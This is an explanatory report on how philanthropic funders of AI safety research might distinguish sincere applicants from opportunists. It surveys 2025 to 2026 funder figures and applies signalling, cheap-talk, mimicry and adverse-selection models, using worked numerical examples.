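# Can funders tell sincere AI safety researchers from people who imitate them to win grants?

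## What funders are looking for and how AI safety money is given

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, as well as work on testing, security and law. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work. Much of the rest depends on grants from philanthropic foundations. Most applicants for those grants say they want to reduce the risks of AI, so the foundations have to decide whom to believe and how much an applicant's sincerity matters.

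Suppose a machine learning researcher, two years out of her doctorate, asks a foundation for $150,000 to spend a year on methods for detecting when a language model conceals its reasoning. A grantmaker, who investigates applications and recommends or decides grants, reads her proposal. He can read her published papers and code, and talk to her former supervisor. He can also ask her what she would do if the first experiment failed, and judge from her answer whether she had already considered it.

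A grant officer cannot see whether an applicant would have applied just as gladly for the same money to make language models more capable. He also cannot see whether she believes what she wrote about catastrophic risk or assembled it from the foundation's website, where the staff explain at length what worries them and which research they would like to fund. He doesn't know how she will spend the later months of the grant, and she may not know either.

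### Sincerity, ability and drift

In this report, a sincere researcher is one who wants to reduce the risks of AI and would choose this work even if it paid less. She may never have faced that choice, so nobody can simply look up what she would do. Sincerity is a matter of degree, depending on how much less pay she would accept, and it doesn't require her to be indifferent to money. An applicant and a funder have shared aims when the applicant wants from the work what the funder wants from it. Funders often call this "value alignment", which is unrelated to AI alignment. An opportunist claims shared aims mainly to get money, status or a career step.

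Some applicants are not motivated by concern about AI safety and do not pretend to be. A cryptographer, for example, may take a safety grant because the puzzle interests her, and say so. A funder who wants that puzzle solved has little reason to mind.

Sincerity and ability are separate qualities, so they can combine in four ways. An engineer who leaves a better-paid job to build tests for dangerous capabilities, and whose tests other teams adopt, is sincere and able. A career changer who has read widely and spent his savings but still cannot get an experiment to run is sincere without being able, and a grantmaker who looks only for commitment may fund him repeatedly. A professor with a strong record in image recognition can be an able opportunist who describes a project he would have done anyway as safety work, which is called relabelling, and then produces a good paper on image recognition.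 An opportunist without ability knows the field's vocabulary but can do little of the research, and applies for renewal at the end of the year with only a few blog posts completed.

The professor is the awkward case. If his project does reduce risk, the funder has only wasted money on work that would have been done without the grant. If it doesn't, a reviewer who checks only the paper's quality will miss the problem, because the paper is good.

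Two other cases look like opportunism from the outside. The first is drift, in which a sincere applicant's aims or beliefs change after the funding arrives. For example, she takes a grant to study the dangers of AI agents, becomes more interested in the agents than in the dangers, and joins a company that sells them. No check at the application stage can catch this, because she is still sincere then. In the second case, a sincere researcher is wrong about the value of her work. She may spend years on a method that cannot scale to advanced systems, or on one that mostly helps developers build stronger models, and her sincerity may even make her slower to give it up. Funders therefore have to judge the idea even when they are sure the applicant is sincere.

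Funders can therefore make two kinds of mistake. They can fund an opportunist or a poor project (a false positive), or reject a sincere and able applicant (a false negative). False negatives are harder to detect because a funded project leaves records, while a rejected applicant may go and do something else.

### Hidden motives and slack effort

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the wrong people because the party making it cannot observe what they are like. In health insurance, for example, the people keenest to buy at a given premium are those who know they are ill. An AI safety grant appeals both to someone who has worried about the problem for years and to someone newly interested because the grant pays better than a university post. The foundation sees their applications but cannot directly observe their motives.

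A funder can look for signals, which are actions that may reveal a hidden quality. One example is two years of unpaid work on the problem before any grants existed. A funder can also screen, which means sorting applicants through methods such as interviews, trial tasks, references and the terms of the grant itself. A signal is most useful when it produces separation, meaning that sincere applicants send it and opportunists don't find it worth copying. Fluency in the field's vocabulary is a poor signal because anyone can acquire some in a weekend of reading.

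Slacking off after the grant is a different problem, which economists call moral hazard, and it is only loosely related to motive. A sincere researcher can burn out or lose a year to a side project, while an opportunist may work extremely hard on a first grant to win a second. Funders can reduce slacking by paying in instalments and requiring progress reports, but these reveal motive only indirectly, and an able opportunist will meet every milestone.

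### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). (Transformer is a news site about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote that Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

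The figures below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to give where their money does the most good. Many of the figures are best guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy comes from doubling its growth over the first half of the year. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another.

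| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff on AI safety (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $350M | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | $100M | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M | 1 |
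| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $20M | 2 |

Taken at face value, these rows add up to about $540 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026.

The funders differ in who judges applications. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in rounds. It recruits people who know the field as temporary grantmakers. One of them, in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), described the job as a month or two of investigation that leads to millions of dollars in grants. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, uses the same procedure and plans four rounds a year. Manifund publishes applications and decisions on its website. Its donors give budgets to individual "regrantors", who decide independently what to fund,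 and money can arrive within days. This arrangement lets Manifund handle 234 grants with one staff member.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which has for years supported individuals and new projects, is closing. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. One of its managers pointed out in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that few others were funding the field in 2017, but several now run high-volume programmes. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* lists a final grant round for late 2026. The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, starts with about $1 million and typically gives early-stage projects between $10,000 and $150,000.

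Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly in the early 2020s. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair of the fund, reports 211 applications and 34 grants for 2020, and 878 applications and 263 grants for the year to March 2023. The share of applicants who got money rose from 16 to 30 per cent. Stronger applicants or a lower standard would each produce that change, and the counts alone don't show which did.

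Governments also fund AI safety research. The US National Science Foundation has funded research on safe learning systems, with a contribution from Open Philanthropy, and Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside research on AI alignment. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also largely funds academic research. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to over $5 million in another.

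AI companies support safety research mostly by employing the researchers. Some of their wealth now also goes to outside applicants, mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and supports the safety of AI models as one of several causes.

### The path of an application

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient Giving staff member, describes three ways a grant from the organisation can start. Someone applies, often in answer to a public call, or an existing grantee comes up for renewal, or the staff decide that a new organisation should exist, look for a person to found it, and help that person start.

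Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published in early 2025, shows the ordinary route to a grant. The foundation listed research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those who passed wrote a full proposal. The foundation did not ask for a history of concern about AI in this call. It welcomed people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics, reasoning that many researchers had switched into safety and done useful work.

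The next step is the investigation. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving's 2026 job notice for its work on global catastrophic risks, describes this as a short practical research project on whether to fund something and at what level. The investigator talks to the applicant, may consult outside experts, and writes up a recommendation. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The same post describes an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the money 12 days after the first conversation.

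An earlier job notice, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), asks for staff who can judge a proposal's feasibility, novelty and possible contribution to a research area, and who can form "holistic perspectives on people and organizations". It does not list the grant applicant's motives separately, though they could easily be considered under that last heading. The foundation is more explicit about the motives of its own staff. The 2026 notice seeks people who "are motivated to work on" catastrophic risks and expects them to put the mission first.

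The asymmetry makes some sense, because a project grant pays for work that someone can inspect afterwards, while a job gives a person discretion over what to do. But many grants give discretion too. Coefficient Giving pays for the general running costs of research organisations, and in 2026 it approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It has also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people who want to found ambitious safety initiatives. A founder with several years of money decides what the work will be, so a funder has far more reason to care what she wants than what the cryptographer wants.

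Grant investigators also help shape the proposals they judge. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025), of Coefficient Giving's technical team, reported that he spent most of his time bringing in better proposals by drafting calls, pitching research agendas to promising people and steering applicants towards bolder plans. In his main example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million, and later founded a software verification company. This may well be good grantmaking, but it makes the final proposal weaker evidence of what the applicant believed beforehand, since some of its reasoning came from the grantmaker.

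### How much money passes each pair of eyes

Mendel said the technical team granted $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, and had three grant investigators in November 2025. Coefficient Giving confirmed the three grantmakers and the $40 million in a notice that month, but put the 2025 total at more than $130 million. If all three worked the whole year, Mendel's 2025 figure works out to about $47 million each, or roughly $200,000 per working day. Mendel thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same as the volume of grants grew.

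Those amounts cover technical research only. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Staff numbers have not kept up. An estimate that circulated in early 2026 put the number of people worldwide who seriously evaluate AI safety grants at 30 to 60. The staff listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about 110, including those at three small funders omitted from the table above, but that count is later and includes people who do not investigate grants.

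The shortage of grantmakers already affects how closely funders examine applicants. In its 2025 notice, the technical team said it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls to free staff to find founders, and that it lacked the capacity to recheck every few months whether each grantee needed more money. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, though it still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones. Faster decisions spare applicants months of waiting, but shorter investigations leave less time for the calls and follow-up questions that might distinguish applicants who care about the problem from those who have merely studied the funder's website.

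### The Anthropic listing

A much larger sum may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has listed its shares on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares.

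The $112 billion pledged is for all causes, from global health to animal welfare, and nobody has published a figure for the part that will go to AI safety. As far as is known, the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Their value also depends on Anthropic's share price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion. Still, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, so even a small fraction of the pledges would be large by the standards of this field.

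Little of the employees' money can arrive immediately, because many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Coefficient Giving expects new donations but does not know how much will come or when, and it is already helping organisations grow so that they can absorb the money. Transformer expects much of the advice to Anthropic's donors to come from Coefficient Giving, Longview and two smaller advisory groups, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. Coefficient Giving and Longview already employ most of the staff in the table. Transformer also reports a worry that donors who own shares in an AI company will favour charities that suit the industry.

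## Theory: when a signal of commitment can be trusted

A grantmaker with only a few hours for each application would save much of that time if sincere applicants had a visible mark that opportunists lacked. The standard theory of such marks comes from hiring, where employers face a similar problem. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how education could separate good workers from poor ones even if it taught them nothing useful for the job.

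In his example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs a more productive worker half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Reaching it costs a less productive worker y*, so he won't bother if y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker half of y*, so she studies as long as y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and what they later produce confirms the employer's rule.

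### The condition for a grant

For a grant, let B be what the money is worth to the applicant personally, including salary, standing and the next career step. B is usually less than the face value, part of which goes on computing and colleagues. Let c_s be what a signal costs a sincere person and c_o what it costs an opportunist. She sends the signal if B covers her cost, and he leaves it alone if B does not cover his. The signal separates them only if

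c_s ≤ B < c_o

How well a signal separates a sincere researcher from an imitator depends on how much harder it is for the imitator to send. Funders learn nothing from a signal that is very hard to send but equally hard for both, because any grant large enough to make it worthwhile for the sincere researcher also makes it worthwhile for the imitator.

Suppose the signal is a year of low-paid safety work before applying. The year costs a sincere person the equivalent of only $30,000, because she finds the work worthwhile. It costs an opportunist $80,000, because he would rather do other work. If the benefit of a grant, B, is $60,000, she gains $30,000 by doing the year and he would lose $20,000, so only she does it. If B is $100,000, he gains $20,000 by copying her, and the funder can no longer tell them apart.

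The funder can respond by asking for more. At 1.25 years the opportunist's cost reaches $100,000 and he breaks even. Any longer and he is better off staying away. The sincere applicant now pays $37,500 instead of $30,000. With these costs, the length of work needed to deter him rises in proportion to B:

| Value of the grant to the applicant (B) | Low-paid work must last just over | Cost to a sincere applicant |
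|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 9 months | $22,500 |
| $100,000 | 15 months | $37,500 |
| $200,000 | 2.5 years | $75,000 |
| $400,000 | 5 years | $150,000 |

A signal that funders can scale up therefore still works as grants grow, but it costs sincere applicants 37.5 cents for each dollar of B. It also delays their arrival, which matters to a funder who thinks the problem is urgent. A signal of fixed size fails once B exceeds c_o, and it can also be too big. Spence considered a market where education was available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit is not enough to deter the less productive workers, and three units cost the more productive workers more than they gain from the higher wage, so neither requirement separates the two groups.

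In this model, requiring more than is needed to separate sincere applicants from imitators is a waste. If B is $60,000, nine months and a day is enough, and a funder who requires a full year costs each sincere applicant about $7,500 more without sorting applicants any better. A requirement can also last without sorting anyone. In some versions of Spence's market, every worker gets the education because the employer assumes that anyone without it is less productive. Since all the workers have it, he can't use it to distinguish between them. He never hires anyone without it, so he never finds out whether his assumption was wrong. A funder who supports only graduates of certain training programmes could be in the same position for years. Her position may be worse, because an employer eventually sees what a worker produces, while a funder may never learn why a grantee wanted the money.

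### Who pays for the sorting

Even a signal that works perfectly may not be worth its cost. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants are sincere, B is $100,000, and the funder loses $100,000 on each opportunist she funds. Requiring 15 months of low-paid work saves her $1 million by keeping out the ten opportunists, but costs the sincere applicants a total of almost $3.4 million. With the same B and the same loss per opportunist, the requirement does more harm than good whenever more than about 73 per cent of applicants are sincere. Low-paid work may help offset this harm by producing useful research, which is an advantage over sacrifices that produce nothing.

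In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann report laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. One player decided whether to trust another with money, and in some games the second player could first spend money on a signal of trustworthiness. The chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under certain conditions lowered it. The researchers explain that many of the players who stood to gain from a betrayal behaved honestly anyway. The sums were small, so the result is only suggestive for grants.

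In their model, a signal can also be informative when it costs both types of player the same, because a player who expects many future dealings gains more from being trusted than one who will take the money once and leave. The cost can then deter only the short-term player. In a grant programme, such a signal would show that an applicant is patient, which a funder could easily mistake for shared aims. It would keep out someone who wants a single year's salary, but not an opportunist planning a twenty-year career on safety grants, who has as much to gain from the funder's trust as a sincere applicant does.

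### Costs that depend on wealth

In the example so far, every sincere applicant had the same cost. In practice, a year on low pay is easy for someone with savings and no children, and close to impossible for someone with debts. Suppose the year costs a wealthy sincere person $15,000 and a wealthy opportunist $40,000, while it costs a poorer sincere person $65,000 and a poorer opportunist $120,000. At each level of wealth, the year still costs the sincere person less, as the theory requires. But if B is $60,000, both wealthy applicants do the year and neither of the poorer ones does, so funders learn which applicants are wealthy but not which are sincere.

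A funder who knew each applicant's wealth could correct for this by requiring two years of sacrifice from the wealthy and nine months from the others. Spence analysed a version of this, in which employers hold visibly different groups to different standards. But funders rarely know an applicant's wealth, and a grantmaker who admires the sacrifice may not think to ask who covered the applicant's living costs.

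### What an applicant's words can convey

Most of what a grantmaker reads is applicants' descriptions of themselves. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to make and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such statements can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome. In equilibrium, the speaker can credibly indicate a range that contains the truth, but not the exact truth.

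Suppose a project might need any amount up to $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and the applicant always wants $100,000 more than the project needs. The funder cannot trust exact figures, because every applicant would add $100,000 if he did. Applicants can still credibly say whether a project is small (needing less than $300,000) or large (needing more). The funder then gives each project the average need for its group, which is $150,000 for small projects and $650,000 for large ones. An applicant whose project needs exactly $300,000 would like $400,000, which is equally far from both grants. Applicants who need less prefer the small grant and those who need more prefer the large one, so nobody gains by lying. The more applicants want beyond what their projects need, the less the funder learns from these claims. Once they want $250,000 more, the funder learns nothing.

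Talk can convey the whole truth when speaker and listener want the same thing, but it conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). A statement of motive is close to the second case, because every applicant wants the funder to think her sincere, whether she is or not. If one way of expressing concern about catastrophic risk raised the chance of a grant, opportunists would use it too. AI systems that draft applications make such imitation even easier.

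What applicants say on other subjects is useful. An applicant choosing between two equally generous grants, one for interpretability research and one for policy, has little reason to lie about which she would do better. A statement that harms the speaker's chances is also believable, so the grantmaker can believe the cryptographer from the previous section when she says that she just likes the puzzle.

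Lying may also be costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a range from cheap talk to situations where people can withhold information but cannot lie. A grantmaker can move an interview away from cheap talk by asking for things he can check. An applicant's statement that he has worried about AI safety for years is cheap talk unless he can support it, for example with a post he wrote in 2019. Some opportunists also dislike lying to someone's face, which counts as a cost in Spence's theory because he includes psychological costs. Nobody knows how many applicants have such scruples.

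### Signs that mimics copy

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described trust as a problem of reading signs. A mimic displays a sign without having the quality that usually goes with it. A grantmaker must therefore decide which signs go with sincerity, and then whether the signs an applicant displays are genuine.

Mimics also hide parts of their past. An opportunist might omit from his CV his time at a start-up that sold engagement software. A sincere researcher who once worked on making models more capable might omit that work too, because she expects the grantmaker to draw the wrong conclusion from it. So an omission of this kind does not prove that an applicant is an opportunist.

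A habit can be good evidence of sincerity while nobody knows funders look for it. Once people find out, opportunists adopt it and sincere people begin to display it on purpose. Funders who publish what they look for help sincere outsiders apply well, but they help mimics just as much.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) turns Gambetta's account into a mathematical model in which checking is costly and imperfect. Let d be the cost of a check, l the loss from accepting a mimic and p the chance that a mimic passes the check. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of mimics among those who show the sign is above d / (l(1 − p)). Suppose a check costs $2,000 of staff time, accepting a mimic costs the funder $100,000, and the check catches 40 per cent of mimics. Checking is then worthwhile only if mimics make up more than 5 per cent of the applicants who show the sign.

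If mimics exceed 5 per cent, the funder checks more applicants and mimicry becomes less attractive. If they fall below 5 per cent, the funder stops checking and mimics return. As long as the funder checks some applicants but not all, the share of mimics settles at 5 per cent. If mimics want the money more, the funder checks more often, but their share stays the same. However, if a shortage of grantmakers raised the cost of a check to $10,000, the share would settle at 25 per cent.

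This balance breaks down when the funder is already checking everyone. A larger prize then draws more mimics if the checks are not very accurate. Fearon also assumes that genuine people never fail a check, which no grantmaker could claim, and that the funder can always check more people when doing so is worthwhile. Coefficient Giving has instead shortened its investigations.

### The signs proposed for this field

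People on the Effective Altruism Forum have discussed which signs of commitment might remain reliable as money comes in. One participant listed kidney donation, a vegan diet, nonprofit work, large gifts to effective charities and involvement in the community, but suspected that all of them would become unreliable under enough pressure. Another replied that most of these, apart from kidney donation, were easy to fake or not very relevant. Some thought funders should worry less about fakes than about people who sincerely overrate their own projects, which none of these signs would reveal.

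A giving pledge, such as a public promise to donate 10 per cent of one's income, is close to cheap talk on the day someone makes it, because the usual pledges are not legally binding. Someone who earns $80,000, keeps the pledge for a year before applying and then drops it has spent $8,000 on a signal that might help him win a grant worth $60,000 to him. Ten years of receipts are much better evidence, especially if the giving began before the applicant thought of seeking a grant. Even so, how much of a sacrifice a $10,000 gift is depends on the donor's finances. And a sincere researcher may have given nothing because she was saving to leave her job and retrain.

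Donating a kidney to a stranger is hard to fake, since hospitals keep records. It involves an operation, several weeks of recovery and a small risk of death, which most opportunists would surely find too much for one grant. But donation is all or nothing, and signals of that kind stop Spence's market from working. Almost all sincere researchers would also find it too much, and some are medically ineligible, so a funder who relied on it would reject nearly everyone worth funding. Donation is also evidence of concern for strangers in general, and only weak evidence of concern about AI. Openly favouring donors would be ethically difficult too, because it would come close to paying for organs, which most countries forbid.

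Veganism requires less sacrifice and is weaker evidence of commitment. A person who enjoys the food gives up little, and an opportunist need only keep to the diet where grantmakers might see him. The sacrifice does not grow with the size of the grant. Veganism is a sign of concern for animals, and committed members of the movement disagree about whether they should be vegan. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in 2023, was vegan.

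Involvement in the community does worst on Spence's test. Going to conferences and helping to run a local group brings friends, job leads and news of what funders want, so an ambitious opportunist may gain more than he gives up before he applies for any grant. He would then have reason to take part however small the grants were, and his involvement would not distinguish him from a sincere member. He can also pick up the diet, the pledge and the vocabulary from the same people, so asking for several signs at once is less likely to make imitation much harder. But involvement also lets other people observe him for years, and what they notice may be better evidence of his sincerity than the involvement itself.

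Ellison (2022), in *Demandingness and Time/Money Tradeoffs are Orthogonal*, looked for costly signals other than living frugally. She was then helping to run Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and pleaded guilty to fraud later that year. Her list included working seven days a week, leaving an enjoyable or prestigious job for a worse one, admitting mistakes when it hurts, and keeping quiet when speaking would do harm. She considered these more efficient signals than frugality because they require sacrifice and also get useful work done. Commenters objected that, apart from long hours, they are hard for others to observe. For example, a grantmaker cannot easily tell when an applicant has held back a harmful remark.

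Long hours are visible, which can also bias how people judge commitment. *Moral signaling through donations of money and time* (Johnson and Park, 2021) found that people judge gifts of time to be more virtuous than gifts of money, even though they correctly believe that the money helps more people. They also see those who give time as more emotionally invested. A grantmaker with the same bias would be impressed by a volunteer who works weekends and might forget to ask what the work achieved.

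Having joined the field before the money came is the hardest of the proposed signs to fake. Spence distinguishes signals, which an applicant can change, from indices, which she cannot. A past record is an index, since nobody who becomes interested in AI safety grants in 2026 can start work in 2014, however large the grant. The record is informative because B was close to zero at the time, so people who joined mostly wanted to do the work for its own sake. Some, though, wanted company or an intriguing puzzle, and some have since become less committed. People could also anticipate the money, so a start in 2023 is weaker evidence than one in 2014. The sign's main defect is that no more people can acquire it. A funder who wants the field to grow has to judge newcomers, including gifted 24-year-olds who were at primary school in 2014.

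Refusing a company salary comes closest to showing sincerity directly, because the applicant has chosen the work for less money. Suppose she turns down $400,000 a year from an AI company, an offer the grantmaker can ask to see, and lives on a grant that pays $150,000. She gives up $250,000 for every year she stays, so the signal gets stronger the longer she stays and the more companies pay. An opportunist would copy her only if the standing of an independent researcher, or the better job it might lead to, were worth more to him than the money he gave up.

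Only people whom AI companies want to hire can show commitment by turning down a job there, so this sign selects for ability as well as sincerity, and a committed researcher without an offer cannot give it. Some people turn down these jobs because they dislike the hours or the city. A researcher who accepts one may still be sincere, if she thinks she can do the most good on an AI company's safety team.

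## Theory: how the amount of money changes who applies and who is funded

Knowing that an applicant has turned down a salary or has a long record helps a grantmaker judge that person. But the amount of money on offer also changes the mix of applicants, and checks that work well on one mix can work badly on another.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of how hidden quality can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as its example. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. One version of the example, put into dollars, has cars worth anything from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $10,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $7,500 on average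 to buyers, so nobody pays $10,000. At $7,500, more owners withdraw, the average value to a buyer drops to $5,625, and buyers refuse again. The same happens at any other price, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place.

### Where grants differ from cars

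Larger grants may attract a smaller share of sincere applicants. A sincere researcher would choose the work even for less, so a cut in pay should drive away opportunists first. But larger grants may also attract more able applicants, much as a higher price brings better cars onto the market, because able researchers have good offers elsewhere and may turn down a small grant. A funder who cuts pay to keep opportunists out could therefore end up with sincere people who cannot do the research.

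A funder can also inspect applications and refuse them, while Akerlof's buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Opportunists can push out sincere applicants by winning grants in their place or by making donors distrust the whole field, whereas bad cars push out good ones by lowering the price. If donors could not tell good safety organisations from bad ones, they might give to none of them, and the field would then resemble Akerlof's car market.

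His account of rural lending in India may be closer to grantmaking. Village moneylenders charged as much as 50 per cent interest, while city banks charged 6 to 10 per cent. Yet an outsider who borrowed from a bank and lent in the village was likely to lose money, because he attracted borrowers whom the moneylender knew well enough to refuse. Donors who become rich from Anthropic's shares could likewise find that some of their first applicants have just been rejected by an established funder.

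### The same checks on a different crowd

Suppose a funder's checks pass 70 per cent of sincere applicants and 20 per cent of opportunists. While grants are small, 80 sincere people and 20 opportunists apply. She funds 56 sincere people and 4 opportunists, so 7 per cent of her grantees are opportunists. Then the grants grow, and 120 sincere people and 200 opportunists apply. Her checks are as good as before, but she now funds 84 sincere people and 40 opportunists, and the opportunists' share is 32 per cent. If her staff are rushed and pass 40 per cent of opportunists, that share reaches 49 per cent.

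| Situation | Sincere people funded | Opportunists funded | Opportunists' share of grantees | Spending per sincere grantee, at $100,000 a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants, careful checks | 56 | 4 | 7% | $107,000 |
| Large grants, careful checks | 84 | 40 | 32% | $148,000 |
| Large grants, hurried checks | 84 | 80 | 49% | $195,000 |

Careful checks pass sincere applicants 3.5 times as often as opportunists, so the ratio of opportunists to sincere people is 3.5 times smaller among grantees than among applicants, whatever the mix of applicants. To bring opportunists back to 7 per cent of grantees after the growth, the funder would have to pass only 3 per cent of opportunists, which would be hard to achieve with interviews.

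The numbers are invented, but funders could realistically end up rushing their checks. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety giving to roughly triple in 2026.

Even so, the funder supports more sincere people after the growth, 84 instead of 56, however careless the checks are. If she has money to spare, she loses only what she would otherwise have done with the opportunists' grants. If her budget is tight, some of those grants would otherwise have gone to sincere applicants. If she can still make only 60 grants and chooses at random among those who pass, she funds about 41 sincere people with careful checks and 31 with hurried ones. If she doubles the budget to 120 grants but the checks stay hurried, she funds about 61, only five more than she funded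 at the start with half the money.

Opportunists may also damage other people's work, for example by publishing misleading results or recommending their friends to donors. If h is the damage one opportunist does, as a fraction of the good one sincere grantee does, the total good is 56 − 4h before the growth, 84 − 40h after it, and 84 − 80h if the checks are hurried. Leaving aside the cost of the grants, growth is worthwhile if h is below 0.78 with careful checks or below 0.37 with hurried ones. Someone who spends a year alone on a useless experiment probably does little damage to anyone else. An opportunist who runs a training programme chooses who enters the field, so the damage could easily exceed both figures.

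The funder's choice also depends on how much better the best projects are than the rest. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) compares projects with one that is only just worth funding. Finding a $1 million project ten times as good as that adds $9 million of value, while turning down a $1 million project half as good as that saves $500,000. Stein-Perlman concludes that funders should be "somewhat muggable", because those who never risk being cheated will miss great projects. But he warns that a funder who is easy to cheat also encourages people to try.

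### Why careless checks attract weak applicants

The example assumed that 200 opportunists would apply. Adda and Ottaviani (2024) model how candidates decide whether to apply in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*. Each candidate knows the merit of her project, loses c by applying, and gains v if she wins. Reviewers see merit imperfectly and fund the applications that look best until the budget runs out. A candidate applies if her chance of winning is at least c/v. If applying takes $600 worth of time and the grant is worth $60,000 to her, she applies if her chance is at least 1 per cent.

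If reviewers made no errors, weak candidates would know they would lose and wouldn't apply. Errors make winning depend less on merit, which gives weak candidates more reason to apply. Adda and Ottaviani, who call these errors noise, prove that with a fixed budget, more noise increases the number of applications. When reviewers can recognise good applicants, those applicants drive out weak ones by making the competition harder, whereas in the car market bad cars drive out good ones.

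Merit in this model means the value of the project. The model fits an opportunist with a poor project well, since he gains most from reviewers' mistakes. It is a bad fit for the professor who relabels good work on image recognition as safety research, because more accurate reviews would make him more confident of winning if reviewers judge only scientific quality.

Adda and Ottaviani tested their theory on the European Research Council, which divides its budget among fields according to how many applications each receives. Until 2014, fields competed for money only within three broad domains, such as the life sciences. After that, they all competed with one another. The researchers used reviewers' grades at Norway's research council to measure how noisy each field's evaluation was, and found that noisier fields gained applications after the change. One standard deviation more noise raised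 applications by about 0.4 standard deviations. The European council's budget rule strengthens this effect, and most AI safety funders don't use such a rule, so the effect may be smaller for them.

In the model, a larger budget lowers the standard that projects have to reach, even if the noise stays the same. Adda and Ottaviani point to 2009, when the US National Institutes of Health received an extra $8.97 billion for outside research. The agency spent about a fifth of its stimulus money on proposals that it had narrowly rejected, and these produced fewer high-impact articles than its regular grants. It announced competitions for the rest, and so many people applied that the success rate fell. In the model, a larger budget lowers the success rate when a few candidates are far better than everyone else, which is plausible in science.

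A funder cannot judge her checks by the success rate, though. In the example with 200 opportunists, the rate falls from 60 to 39 per cent when they arrive, then rises to 51 per cent when the reviewers start to hurry.

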